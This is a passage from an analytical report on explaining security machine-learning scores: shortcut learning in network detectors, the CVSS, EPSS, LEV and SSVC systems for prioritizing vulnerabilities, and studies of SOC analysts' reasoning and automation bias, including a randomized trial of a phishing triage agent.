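High fidelity overall can also hide poor fidelity on rare inputs. In the worked example, the detector calls eight files malicious that the tree predicts it will pass. If those eight are the only ransomware in the collection, the tree is wrong about every ransomware file, yet its fidelity is still 0.989. Pruning makes this more likely because it removes the branches that handle the fewest examples. Jacobs and colleagues argue that these small branches often reflect quirks of the training data and can be ignored.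 Ignoring them is reasonable when the aim is to find a major shortcut, but it is a poor way to account for a single decision, because serious attacks are rare and the branch that handled the case a board asks about may have been pruned.

Trustee is therefore better at finding faults than at certifying a detector, because one confirmed shortcut shows that a model is unreliable, but a sensible-looking tree does not show that it is sound. Feature attribution can help explain a single score by estimating how much each property of the input contributed to it. Jacobs and colleagues warn that it too can mislead, depending on which cases people examine.

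Using a readable tree as the detector would avoid the problem of imitation. Jacobs and colleagues think network data are generally too complex for this to be practical. Their own VPN result is some evidence against that view, since a tree of three questions did as well as the neural network on the test data. They acknowledge that a very small tree may mean the task is simple and needs no machine learning. In that case, the buyer of an opaque detector gives up readable reasons and gains nothing in return.

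### Where the accidental cues come from

The cues in these cases came from the way people had collected the data. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* shows that such problems were common in security research. Its authors examined 30 papers from leading security conferences over ten years and looked for ten pitfalls. Every paper had at least three. An updated version by Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, gives the share of papers in which each pitfall was clearly present. Six of them bear on shortcuts and on the Cylance case:

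| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent real conditions | 60% |
| Data snooping | The model learns from information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| Lab-only evaluation | The developers test only in a laboratory and don't discuss the practical limits | 47% |
| Spurious correlations | Accidental cues separate attacks from harmless activity | 20% |
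| Inappropriate threat model | The developers ignore attacks on the detector itself | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | Some examples have the wrong label | 10% |

Including papers with only a partial problem, sampling bias affected 90% of papers and data snooping 73%. A common form of snooping is to mix old and new malware when splitting the data into training and test sets. The model then learns from samples that did not yet exist when some of the test files appeared, which no real detector can do.

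The 20% figure for spurious correlations is probably too low. A reader can often tell from a paper how its authors chose their data, but not whether the model learned a shortcut they never noticed. The review also provides little evidence about commercial products, whose vendors may have better data and whose methods outsiders often can't examine.

*Dos and Don'ts* recommends using explanation software, despite its limits, to find spurious correlations, and using simple models for comparison. It also notes that whether a cue is spurious depends on the detector's purpose. For example, a detector may learn to flag all traffic from one region because most attacks in its training data came from there. A company with no customers in that region might be content to block it, but that would be a policy, which the company should choose knowingly rather than adopt by accident with a detector.

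Better data can remove a shortcut once someone has found it. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes an experiment in which four different models all learned to rely on the time-to-live counter, because nearly all the computers that produced the harmless traffic had the same value. The researchers collected new data to correct this. They then used Trustee to find another shortcut, based on how much data a computer offers to receive at the start of a connection, and collected data again. After that, they saw no obvious shortcuts in the trees. These fixes required control over how the data were collected, which a company that buys a finished detector does not have.

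### Findings from 2025 and 2026

The Cylance and Trustee studies describe detectors that are now several years old, but more recent work suggests that newer kinds of model still have the problem. In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (January 2025), Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues reviewed nine models from eight papers, all with F1 scores close to 1. They defined a credible model as one that works in new settings and whose decisions people understand, and they judged that none of the nine qualified. In every case, they traced the problem to the training data.

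This is weaker evidence than "none of nine" suggests. Seven of the nine models had already appeared in the 2022 study, the search for papers was informal, and several of the reviewers had developed Trustee. The article is an editorial published without peer review. It mainly adds two models from 2022 and 2023 that use transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Willinger and colleagues found them just as vulnerable to shortcuts. They want journals to reject papers that report only a high score, and to require authors to show that shortcuts don't account for it. They concede that a decision tree can't adequately imitate every opaque model.

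Advice for people who build detectors now covers these problems in detail. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) explains how recording equipment can distort the data. If a device records only one packet in a hundred, the gaps between packets appear longer than they were, and very short connections may disappear. If its clock is accurate only to a millisecond, packets that arrived a tenth of a millisecond apart appear simultaneous. Detectors can easily use such distortions as shortcuts. If a laboratory recorded its attacks with one device and its harmless traffic with another, it could end up with a detector that recognizes the device rather than the attack.

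Explanations for detectors that monitor individual computers can also be unstable. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) builds on KAIROS, a detector that learns the normal sequence of events on a computer and gives a high score to events it predicts badly. KAIROS alerts show the suspicious events and the connections between them, but not why the model scored them as abnormal. *PROVEX* adds software that picks out the events that contributed most to the score.

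They found that small changes in the starting values of standard explanation methods could change which events the methods selected. Two analysts could therefore run the same method on the same alert and give a board different reasons, and neither would necessarily be wrong. An attack leaves several traces, such as a program that starts unexpectedly and a file it then opens, and either may be enough to explain the high score. But a standard method may pick one arbitrarily and leave out the other.

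Their solution is to average many possible explanations, which also lets them estimate how uncertain each event's importance is. They tested it on a known attack from a 2018 exercise, so they could compare the selected events with what had happened. An analyst with a new alert can't make that comparison and needs the uncertainty estimates more, but the software does not yet include them in its final report.

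## Vulnerability scores and the decision to patch

Security teams also rely on scores to decide which software flaws to fix first. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, reports that FIRST expects about 66,000 new entries in 2026 in CVE, the public catalog that gives each known flaw a number. Companies can't keep up. According to research that Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, cite, the median company fixes 15.5% of its open flaws in a month, and a quarter of companies fix less than 6.6%. (The first author is Jay Jacobs, not the Jacobs of the Trustee study.)

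Companies could do much more with that capacity if they knew which flaws mattered, because attackers ignore most of them. Jacobs and colleagues found recorded attacks on only 6.4% of published flaws over six and a half years. But fixing some flaws first means leaving others open, and if an intruder gets in through a flaw that a company postponed, its managers will have to explain the delay.

Three public systems help with the choice. CVSS grades severity by a published formula, EPSS predicts attacks with a machine-learning model, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that leads from questions about a flaw to an action. CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in older versions of the WordPress add-on SupportCandy, shows how they differ. Those versions did not properly check what users typed. Suppose that on November 22, 2024, a company still runs one of them on its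 customer support site.

### CVSS and its formula

In version 3.1 of CVSS, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. Five concern the attack: where the attacker must be, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires, whether a user has to help, and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. The other three concern harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Each answer has a published number, and an equation combines the numbers.

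Suppose the analyst judges that anyone on the internet could attack the support site easily, without an account or a user's help. The damage would stay within the site, but the attacker could read, change and disable everything on it. The score is then:

- impact: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.87
- ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- base score: 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8

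The manager could tell an auditor, "We rated this flaw 9.8 out of 10 because anyone on the internet could take over the support site without an account."

An auditor can check the arithmetic behind a CVSS score and dispute any of the answers used to calculate it, but the formula's constants are harder to defend. In 2018, CERT/CC criticized CVSS partly because nobody had justified the formula. Version 4.0 replaced the equation with a table of scores that draws on experts' comparisons of flaws. With either version, an analyst can fully explain a score and still have little evidence that the company should fix that flaw before others.

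FIRST's *The EPSS Model* defines three measures for comparing ways to choose which flaws to fix. Effort is the share of all flaws that a company would have to fix. Efficiency (precision) is the share of those flaws that attackers then try to use within 30 days. Coverage (recall) is the share of all attacked flaws that the company would have fixed. The table gives FIRST's results for October 2023 and later results from *Introducing EPSS v4*, a 2025 announcement by Empirical Security, whose team helped create EPSS.

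| Rule for choosing flaws | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher, October 2023 | 57.4% | 4.0% | 82.2% |
| EPSS 10% or higher (version 3), October 2023 | 2.7% | 65.2% | 63.2% |
| CVSS 7 or higher, 2025 | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS at about the same coverage (version 4), 2025 | 6% | 47% | about 75% |

Attackers tried to use about 2.8% of the flaws in the 2023 test, so a company that picked flaws at random would have had an efficiency of about 2.8%. The CVSS rule barely improved on that. EPSS was far more efficient, but at a 10% cutoff it missed 1,417 attacked flaws, while CVSS missed 686. The 2025 comparison is fairer because it holds coverage roughly constant, and in it EPSS required about an eighth as much work as CVSS.

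All of these figures count attacked flaws and don't measure the damage from the attacks. This puts CVSS at a disadvantage because it measures severity. A company may sensibly fix a flaw on its payment servers before one on a screen in the lobby, even if attackers are more likely to exploit the flaw on the screen.

### EPSS and its predictions

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) describes the original system, which predicted whether attackers would use a flaw within a year of its publication. It used 16 facts about each flaw and a formula simple enough for a spreadsheet. Version 2, released in 2022, used machine learning and more than 1,000 facts. It also shortened the prediction period to 30 days, which is closer to the period over which companies plan their updates.

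Version 3 used 1,477 facts, more than 1,000 of which record which company made the software. The rest include words from the flaw's description, the answers behind its CVSS score, its age, mentions on Twitter and the availability of attack code. The model adds up the results of 65 decision trees, each built to reduce the errors left by the earlier trees. A path through one tree can include up to 20 questions. A patient reader could follow that path, but not how the 65 trees together produce a score.

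The current version, the fifth, was released on June 15, 2026, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The announcement reports a score of 0.633 on a test of how well the model ranks attacked flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data and about 0.025 for random guessing. It gives no coverage or efficiency for version 5, so the version 4 figures in the table remain the most useful guide. These are the developer's own measurements, and the company sells support for EPSS. It also claims an efficiency of 99.3% for one of the other prediction models it sells and promises "data you can defend in a board meeting", but that figure doesn't apply to EPSS.

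On November 22, 2024, EPSS gave an 8% probability that someone's sensors would record an attempt to use the SupportCandy flaw in the next 30 days, whether or not the attempt succeeded. This is not the probability that anyone will attack this particular company. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that the sensors mostly recognize known attack patterns, detect attacks over a network better than other kinds, and can't distinguish researchers from criminals.

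FIRST publishes no official cutoffs for EPSS, and *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS, unlike CVSS and SSVC, has no category labels. A company therefore has to choose and defend its own threshold. If it chose 10%, the manager could say, "EPSS version 3 gave an 8% chance of recorded attack attempts in the next 30 days. We patch early when the score is 10% or higher, a cutoff that caught 63% of attacked flaws in an October 2023 test."

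The date and version belong in that sentence because the model changes. According to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, that flaw's score rose from 0.04% to 0.71% on June 15, 2026. Version 5 came out that day, so the new model probably caused the jump, rather than news about the flaw. Empirical Security's *EPSS* describes a similar effect in the change from version 3 to version 4. The same cutoff came to mean something different, probably because the developers had added records of malware activity.

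### Shapley attribution

The auditor may also ask why the score was 8% rather than 2% or 40%. Developers often answer this with Shapley feature attribution, which divides a model's output among the facts that went into it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 to divide winnings among cooperating players. The software adds the facts one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages the results over every possible order.

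A hypothetical model scores a flaw using two facts: attack code is public (A), and attackers can reach the flaw over the internet (B). The model gives 0.02 when neither fact is known, 0.10 with only A, 0.06 with only B, and 0.40 with both.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34 | 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 |
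| Average | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The two credits add up to 0.38, the full rise from 0.02 to 0.40. Ten facts can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so software for large models uses mathematical shortcuts or estimates.

From the result, a manager can see which facts influenced the score most and are therefore worth checking. If the public attack code turns out to be a hoax, the score is wrong, but the credit of 0.21 doesn't show by how much. Without the attack code, the model gives 0.06, which is 0.34 lower. Separately, the two facts add 0.08 and 0.04, but most of the rise, 0.26, appears only when both are present. Shapley's rule splits that 0.26 equally between them, and the final credits don't show how much of each came from the combination.

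This makes attributions easy to misread. F5 Labs, a security company's research group, reproduces FIRST's chart of the characteristics that matter most in EPSS. F5 Labs infers that a highly weighted characteristic appeared more often among attacked flaws, whatever their other characteristics. The chart doesn't support this, because it shows the size of a characteristic's influence without separating increases from decreases, and a characteristic's weight varies from flaw to flaw. In the worked example, A's weight is 0.08 alone and 0.34 alongside B.

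A credit also does not identify a cause. Attackers may have used a flaw for weeks before anyone published the code, and a popular product may attract both attackers and people who write about it. Deleting the code from the internet would not necessarily make an attack less likely. The credits also depend on how the software handles a fact that is "not known". It may substitute values from the average flaw or some other baseline, and the choice can change the credits.

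A manager also can't use the credits as a reason to act. They show how the model arrived at 0.40, but not whether the company uses the affected software, what data an attacker could reach, or whether the patch might break something.

### NIST's criticism of EPSS

EPSS's developers use records of past attacks to train the model, but not to calculate its daily scores. Past attacks show that a flaw is useful to attackers and that they can reach it, which makes further attacks more likely. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, argue that EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used, and conclude that companies should not rely on EPSS alone.

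FIRST largely agrees. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* advises users to let evidence of attacks override the score, and gives two reasons for leaving that evidence out of the model. First, when the developers tried including it, the model gave very low scores to all flaws without recorded attacks, although the sensors might have missed attacks on them. Second, the companies that supply the attack records also sell them, and a score that revealed recent attacks would give away part of their product.

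Version 3 of EPSS had some information about past attacks, though not the detailed records, so Mell and Spring go too far when they call the model blind to past exploitation. One of its inputs was whether a flaw appeared in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks.

Their proposed remedy is a separate number, called LEV, which estimates the probability that someone has already observed an attack:

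LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is a flaw's EPSS score at the start of its first 30 days, p₂ the score at the start of the next 30, and so on. If the last period is incomplete, the formula reduces its score in proportion to its length. Each bracket is the chance that a period passes without an observed attack, so their product is the chance of no observed attack in any period. The SupportCandy flaw had 20 periods by December 12, 2024. Although its score never exceeded 0.16 at the start of a period, the product is only 0.30, which makes the LEV 0.70.

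The SupportCandy flaw therefore had an 8% chance of a recorded attack in the coming month and, by this estimate, at least a 70% chance of a recorded attack in the past. Mell and Spring suggest ranking each flaw by the highest of its EPSS score, its LEV score, and a value of 1.0 if it is on a list of known exploited flaws. The SupportCandy flaw would rank at 0.70 unless it were on such a list.

The 70% may be much too high, however, because the formula treats each period as a fresh chance of attack. Suppose 100 similar flaws each score 5% for 20 periods. Attackers who pick five at random each period will have used about 64 of the flaws by the end, while attackers who keep returning to the same five will have used only those five. EPSS could be well calibrated in both cases, but LEV would give each flaw 64% either way. In the second case, LEV is a large overestimate rather than the lower bound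 that Mell and Spring derive.

Some evidence suggests such an overestimate. LEV predicts that about 39,900 of all the flaws in the catalog have observed attacks, while Empirical Security says it trains its models on a little over 19,000 known exploited flaws. The two counts may not cover the same observations, and Mell and Spring warn that their estimates are less reliable for older flaws. Their list of possible sources of error also includes a false assumption of independence, and they acknowledge that they can't measure LEV's accuracy without non-public attack data.

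LEV isn't meant to replace lists of known attacks. Even a cutoff of 10% catches less than 60% of the flaws in CISA's catalog. That catalog is also far from complete. Jacobs and colleagues found that a company that fixed only the flaws on it would have covered 5.9% of those attacked in December 2022. The company with the support site can best use the 70% score as a reason to search its own logs for signs of an earlier attack.

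### SSVC and its questions

SSVC gives such evidence a direct role. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, published the first version in 2019 as its own attempt to improve on CVSS, and Spring was among its developers. Its output is an action instead of a number. CISA adapted the tree for its own use and for other organizations, with four questions:

- Exploitation: is there no sign of attacks, public attack code, or active use by attackers?
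- Automation: could attackers automate the attack against many targets?
- Technical impact: would they gain partial or total control of the software?
- Mission and well-being: would the effect on the organization's essential work and on people's welfare be low, medium or high?

The answers give 36 possible paths, each ending in one of four actions. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Track*" means doing so while watching closely for changes. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. "Act" means involving senior leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

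Suppose the company's analyst has found public attack code for the SupportCandy flaw but no attacks. An attacker could automate the attack and gain total control, and the effect on the company's mission would be medium. The result is Track*. The manager could say, "We left the fix for the normal update cycle and watched for attacks, because we had found none and the support site is not essential to our work."

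Of the three statements to the auditor, only this one explains a decision in terms of the company's own situation. It also lets the auditor question the weak points by asking who rated the effect as medium and how hard the analyst looked for attacks. A careless search could have serious consequences, because a single credible report of an attack would have changed the result from Track* to Act.

A readable decision tree may still sort flaws badly. Coverage and efficiency are difficult to measure for SSVC because two companies can correctly choose different actions for the same flaw. A company can at least have two analysts assess the same cases separately and check how often they agree. If they often disagree, the reasons the company gives an auditor will depend on which analyst handled the case.

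### The dispute over interpretable models

In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using readable models rather than explaining opaque ones. She reasons that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would itself be a complete model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, as the surrogate trees for attack detectors were.

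Rudin also disputes the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate. She finds that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organized facts. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. A model with a few rules based on age, sex and prior offenses was about as accurate. A readable model also lets people notice errors in the data, such as a mistyped criminal record.

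She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs equally well. A milder version would require anyone who offers an opaque model to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

EPSS's developers chose accuracy over readability. On data from December 2022, the readable first version scored 0.30 on a ranking test where 1 is perfect, version 2 scored 0.43, and version 3 scored 0.78. CVSS scored 0.05. For a company that must choose among thousands of flaws each month, a good hit rate may be worth more than a separate reason for every flaw.

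These figures don't refute Rudin, though, because much of the improvement may come from better data and a closer match to the test. The first version used 16 facts from the day a flaw was published and predicted a year ahead, while version 3 used 1,477 facts, refreshed them daily and predicted over 30 days, the period used in the test. To find out how much this mattered, someone would have to train a readable model on the same data. Jacobs and colleagues compared version 3 with a transformer, which is even harder to interpret and scored 0.74, but not with a modern readable model. FIRST says that simpler models fit the data less well, but gives no figures in its explanation. EPSS relies on tables of named facts, the kind of data on which Rudin expects readable models to succeed.

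Defenders of EPSS can also point out that its developers test it openly. They published their methods and results in a research paper, and anyone can download the scores for past days. Few vendors publish their predictions before the outcome is known. But FIRST doesn't share the data, the model or the code, partly because of its agreements with commercial suppliers, so few people could repeat the tests. An outsider who wants to check the scores needs independent records of attacks, and Mell and Spring could not find any that were public.

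Accuracy on average is also of limited help when a board asks about one flaw. FIRST expects individual scores to look wrong sometimes, and hopes that they approach the true probability across many similar flaws. If attackers breach the company through a flaw that scored 8%, the manager can cite the system's track record but can't explain why that flaw scored lower than another.

A company can also combine the approaches. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* describes several ways to use EPSS within an SSVC tree. For example, a company could treat a score above 10% as a sign of likely attacks and answer the tree's remaining questions itself. An auditor could then follow every step of the decision except the calculation of the score. The company would still have to defend its cutoff, because changing one answer in CISA's tree was enough to move the SupportCandy flaw from Track* to Act.

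## What explanations do to the people who sort alerts

An explanation of a security score usually reaches a SOC analyst before it reaches a manager or an auditor. The analyst may like the explanation, trust the model more because of it, or make better decisions with its help. These three outcomes are distinct, though people often treat them as the same. A clear and pleasant explanation of a wrong verdict can appeal to the analyst and increase their trust in the model while making their decision worse.

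Researchers can easily measure liking and trust with a questionnaire, but to measure decisions they need cases with known answers and, ideally, a comparison group that gets no explanation. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) describes an experiment that includes such a group and measures understanding, trust and satisfaction separately. Security research has little evidence of this quality. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset had evidence from working SOCs.

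### How well analysts explain their own decisions

The accountability argument requires people to give reasons for their decisions, so it matters how well they can do that without a model. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 full-time analysts at one SOC in the region of Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They gave the analysts six real cases from that SOC, the usual tools and 30 minutes, but did not allow AI. For each case, the analyst had to decide whether the alarm was real and write down why. The researchers generally accepted a reason if it showed that the analyst understood the cause of the alarm, or if it would be useful to a colleague.

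| Case | Right decisions (of 12) | Right decisions with a valid reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by the company's own server | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allowed | 11 | 1 |
| Computer trying to contact an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions that resembled an attack | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script that a security product quarantined | 10 | 4 |

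The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions. Moosmann and colleagues report that the analysts gave valid reasons for 22 of those 60, although the paper's results for the individual cases add up to 23. Either count is less than 40% of the correct decisions.

The scan was easy to explain because the company's equipment database identified the server that ran it. The developers' traffic was harmless for business reasons that did not appear in the logs. Eleven analysts correctly judged it harmless, some because it felt normal, but only one could explain why it was. In other cases, analysts copied the alert's name as their reason, or wrote that a security product had recognized the file as malicious, which is true of any such alert. Analysts' experience and confidence poorly predicted how good their reasons were.

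The researchers don't claim that other SOCs would get the same result. The analysts had about five minutes per case, could not consult colleagues, and may have understood more than they wrote. One case is also doubtful, because the researchers scored the Windows traffic as a false alarm but call it a true alarm in a footnote.

Even so, the study suggests that replacing an unexplained score with an analyst's judgment would not close the accountability gap, because the company would often get a correct decision that nobody could defend. Better-organized evidence might help, since nearly all the information the analysts said they lacked was in the logs or the equipment database. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant they built to gather such evidence for a university SOC. Analysts reused its output in the closing report in more than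 90% of cases, which shows that they found it useful, but not that it was correct.

### What analysts say they want

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 for *Too Much to Trust?* (2025). During triage, the interviewees wanted a short summary, the signs of an attack and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using charts showing how much each fact contributed to a score. A confidence percentage meant more to them if they knew which logs or past incidents supported it. Senior analysts who search for hidden attackers wanted more detail about the model than junior analysts did.

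Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a failed attempt to log in as "admin". Shapley attribution and similar methods would explain the score by highlighting terms such as "invalid user" and "admin" in the log. The researchers would instead tell the analyst that the same address had tried several computers, that this computer has no user called "admin", and that the attempts match a known attack campaign. These facts justify acting on the alert, and analysts in this study mostly asked for that kind of justification.

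In interviews, analysts said they would accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. One said extra information would save time even if it were right only 60% of the time. This trust in explanations is a little worrying. Accepting less accuracy in exchange for explanations makes sense if they help analysts find the additional errors, but we can't tell from the interviews whether they do.

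The same caution applies to the researchers' "trust-explainability curve", on which trust rises with the amount of detail and then falls, because they derived it from what interviewees said rather than from decisions. They also report a pilot of their own explanation system, in which the average time per alert fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. Participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, compared with 64% for basic explanations, but such a match is desirable only if the model is well calibrated. The researchers don't say how many people took part.

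Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, describe a system CrowdStrike already uses to look for intruders who log in to a customer's security console and, for example, switch off its detections. They too consider a risk score insufficient by itself, because investigators would not know whether to start with the browser, the network address or the user's actions. The system therefore lists the risk factors behind each alert. In one example, a user had performed a suspicious action three times with a suspicious browser, and an open security ticket linked the user to a known attacker.

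In a five-month trial, investigators reviewed 173 of these alerts and found 23 real cases, or about one in eight. When most alerts are false, a good explanation is useful largely because it helps someone dismiss them. Investigators also learned from the explanations that certain factors kept appearing in false alarms, and the engineers changed or removed those factors. Drew and colleagues did not compare investigators who had explanations with those who had only the score, so their view of bare scores is a professional judgment rather than an experimental result.

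Explanations take time to read. The University at Buffalo School of Management's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* summarizes 32 interviews that Raghvendra Singh, a PhD candidate, conducted with analysts, security executives and others. He uses "explanation load" to mean the work of evaluating the confidence scores and evidence that come with each alert. AI tools may leave analysts with fewer alerts, but each one takes more interpretation.

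Singh's interviewees also considered whether a decision would stand up to regulators, lawyers or internal auditors. Some organizations require a second opinion or formal documentation when someone overrides the AI. If only disagreement requires paperwork, a busy analyst has a reason to agree, and the company could end up with the least documentation for decisions in which nobody questioned the model. The school says AI wrote its article and a staff member edited it. The article gives no figures for how common these practices are.

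### A counterfactual for a suspicious login

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the model's output. Suppose someone logs in to an employee's account at 3 a.m. from a foreign country, on an unfamiliar laptop, after five wrong passwords, and a model scores the login. The model starts at 0.10 and adds 0.35 for the country, 0.25 for the laptop, 0.10 for the hour and 0.15 for the wrong passwords. The total is 0.95, and the system locks the account at any score of 0.75 or higher.

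| Change to the login | New score | Does the system lock the account? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | Yes |
| Usual country | 0.60 | No |
| Usual laptop | 0.70 | No |
| Working hours | 0.85 | Yes |
| No wrong passwords | 0.80 | Yes |
| Working hours and no wrong passwords | 0.70 | No |

An analyst might read the explanation, "The system would not have locked this account if the login had come from the employee's usual laptop." The analyst can then check whether the employee has a new laptop. If the IT department issued one on Friday, the unfamiliar laptop is no longer suspicious, and the remaining facts would not have been enough to lock the account.

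The statement describes how the model behaves, not how much danger there is. A thief who had stolen the employee's usual laptop would score 0.70 and keep access to the account. The table also contains three changes that would each have prevented the lock, and the product's designers decide which one the analyst sees. If they had chosen the country, the analyst would have checked the employee's travel plans instead of the laptop.

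### Four formats compared

Mona Rajhans, a software engineering manager at Palo Alto Networks, compared counterfactuals with three other explanation formats in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026). Rajhans recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. Each participant sorted 16 simulated alerts with AI recommendations, four in each format. The other formats were a visual display of the model's confidence, a written reason of two or three sentences, and a confidence bar with a written reason that participants could choose to open.

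| Measure | Confidence display | Written reason | Counterfactual | Bar with optional reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Reported trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

Participants made more correct decisions with counterfactuals than with written reasons alone, but they took longer and found the work harder. Written reasons were the fastest format, and the less experienced participants sometimes accepted them uncritically. The difference between 78% and 82% was not statistically significant. The combined format still did surprisingly well, given that its two parts were the least successful formats separately. Having to open the reason may have made people think about it more. But each percentage comes from only 96 decisions,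 and Rajhans calls for larger studies.

Rajhans labels the last row "trust calibration", but the questionnaire measures how much trust participants reported, not whether that trust was warranted. She also doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right, so the better decisions could mean that participants caught more bad advice or followed more good advice. Every participant received AI advice, so the experiment can't show whether any of the formats was better than no advice. The tasks were also much simpler than real triage. Participants spent about 20 seconds on each alert, while the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study found five minutes too short.

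### Wrong advice in a randomized trial

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Measuring it requires a machine that is sometimes wrong and a group of people who work without it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports such an experiment at Microsoft, involving 167 outside security analysts and a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails reported as phishing. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.

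Each analyst judged 25 emails. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open a file with its reasons, while a control group of 52 worked without AI. A third group of 59 received the emails in the agent's order, without knowing an agent was involved.

The agent classified every email in the original collection correctly, so Bono planted some errors. To create a false all-clear, he gave a malicious email a "not malicious" verdict and attached the agent's reason for clearing a similar but harmless email. For example, an email that impersonated Microsoft 365 got the reason the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono made sure no detail in the reason obviously conflicted with the email.

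| Agent's verdict | Emails per analyst | Analysts' errors with advice | Analysts' errors without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 4 | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, wrong | 1 | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 19 | 14% | 35% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 1 | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly called an attack email safe, analysts who received its advice missed the attack 46% of the time, nearly three times as often as the control group. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the comparison rests on fewer than 40 misses, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). False alarms had no clear effect. Analysts apparently kept checking the emails that the agent called malicious and checked the rest less carefully.

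The advice still reduced errors overall, from about eight per analyst to about four, based on multiplying the error rates by the number of emails. Both groups missed roughly 0.9 attacks per analyst. But the agent had also missed about half of the attacks that the advised group missed, compared with about a fifth of those that the control group missed. This matters to a company that relies on people to catch the agent's mistakes, because analysts who worked alone caught 83% of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared, while those who saw its verdict caught 54%.

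Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent classifies as harmless has little benefit. Microsoft's product closes those emails without review, which saves a great deal of time. Yet even the advised analysts caught more than half of the harmful emails the agent had misclassified as harmless, and automatic closing would catch none. A company could compromise by having an analyst check a sample of the closed emails without seeing the agent's verdicts.

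The trial does not show how much of the harm came from the explanations, because no group saw verdicts without reasons and some analysts may never have opened the file containing the reasons. Bono had also told the advised group that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were about 95% correct, so agreeing with them was often sensible. The analysts were not simply careless, because Bono paid them by results and gave four times as many points for spotting a malicious email as for clearing a harmless one.

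The wording of advice may also affect how people respond to it. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) ran a simulated triage exercise in which participants were more likely to accept recommendations that were worded assertively. Frequent high-confidence recommendations also led people to accept the system's output sooner, while early mistakes made some of them distrust it for the rest of the session. The evidence is weak, partly because Malamas and Koutras don't say how many people took part, and not all of them were analysts. They also write that everyone saw the same sequence of alerts, which is hard to reconcile with their comparison of people who saw an early mistake with people who didn't.

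### When an explanation hides an error

An explanation can help an analyst catch an error if it points to a fact the analyst can check without the model, such as the date the IT department issued a laptop. It makes an error harder to catch if it gives the analyst a reason to stop looking, as the history of false alarms about phone software did in the 3CX case.

Wrongly accepting an all-clear is more dangerous than wrongly accepting an alarm, because the analyst stops investigating. An analyst who accepts a false alarm will usually investigate further and may discover the mistake. In Bono's experiment, the reasons taken from a different message were hard to question because they still suited the type of email.

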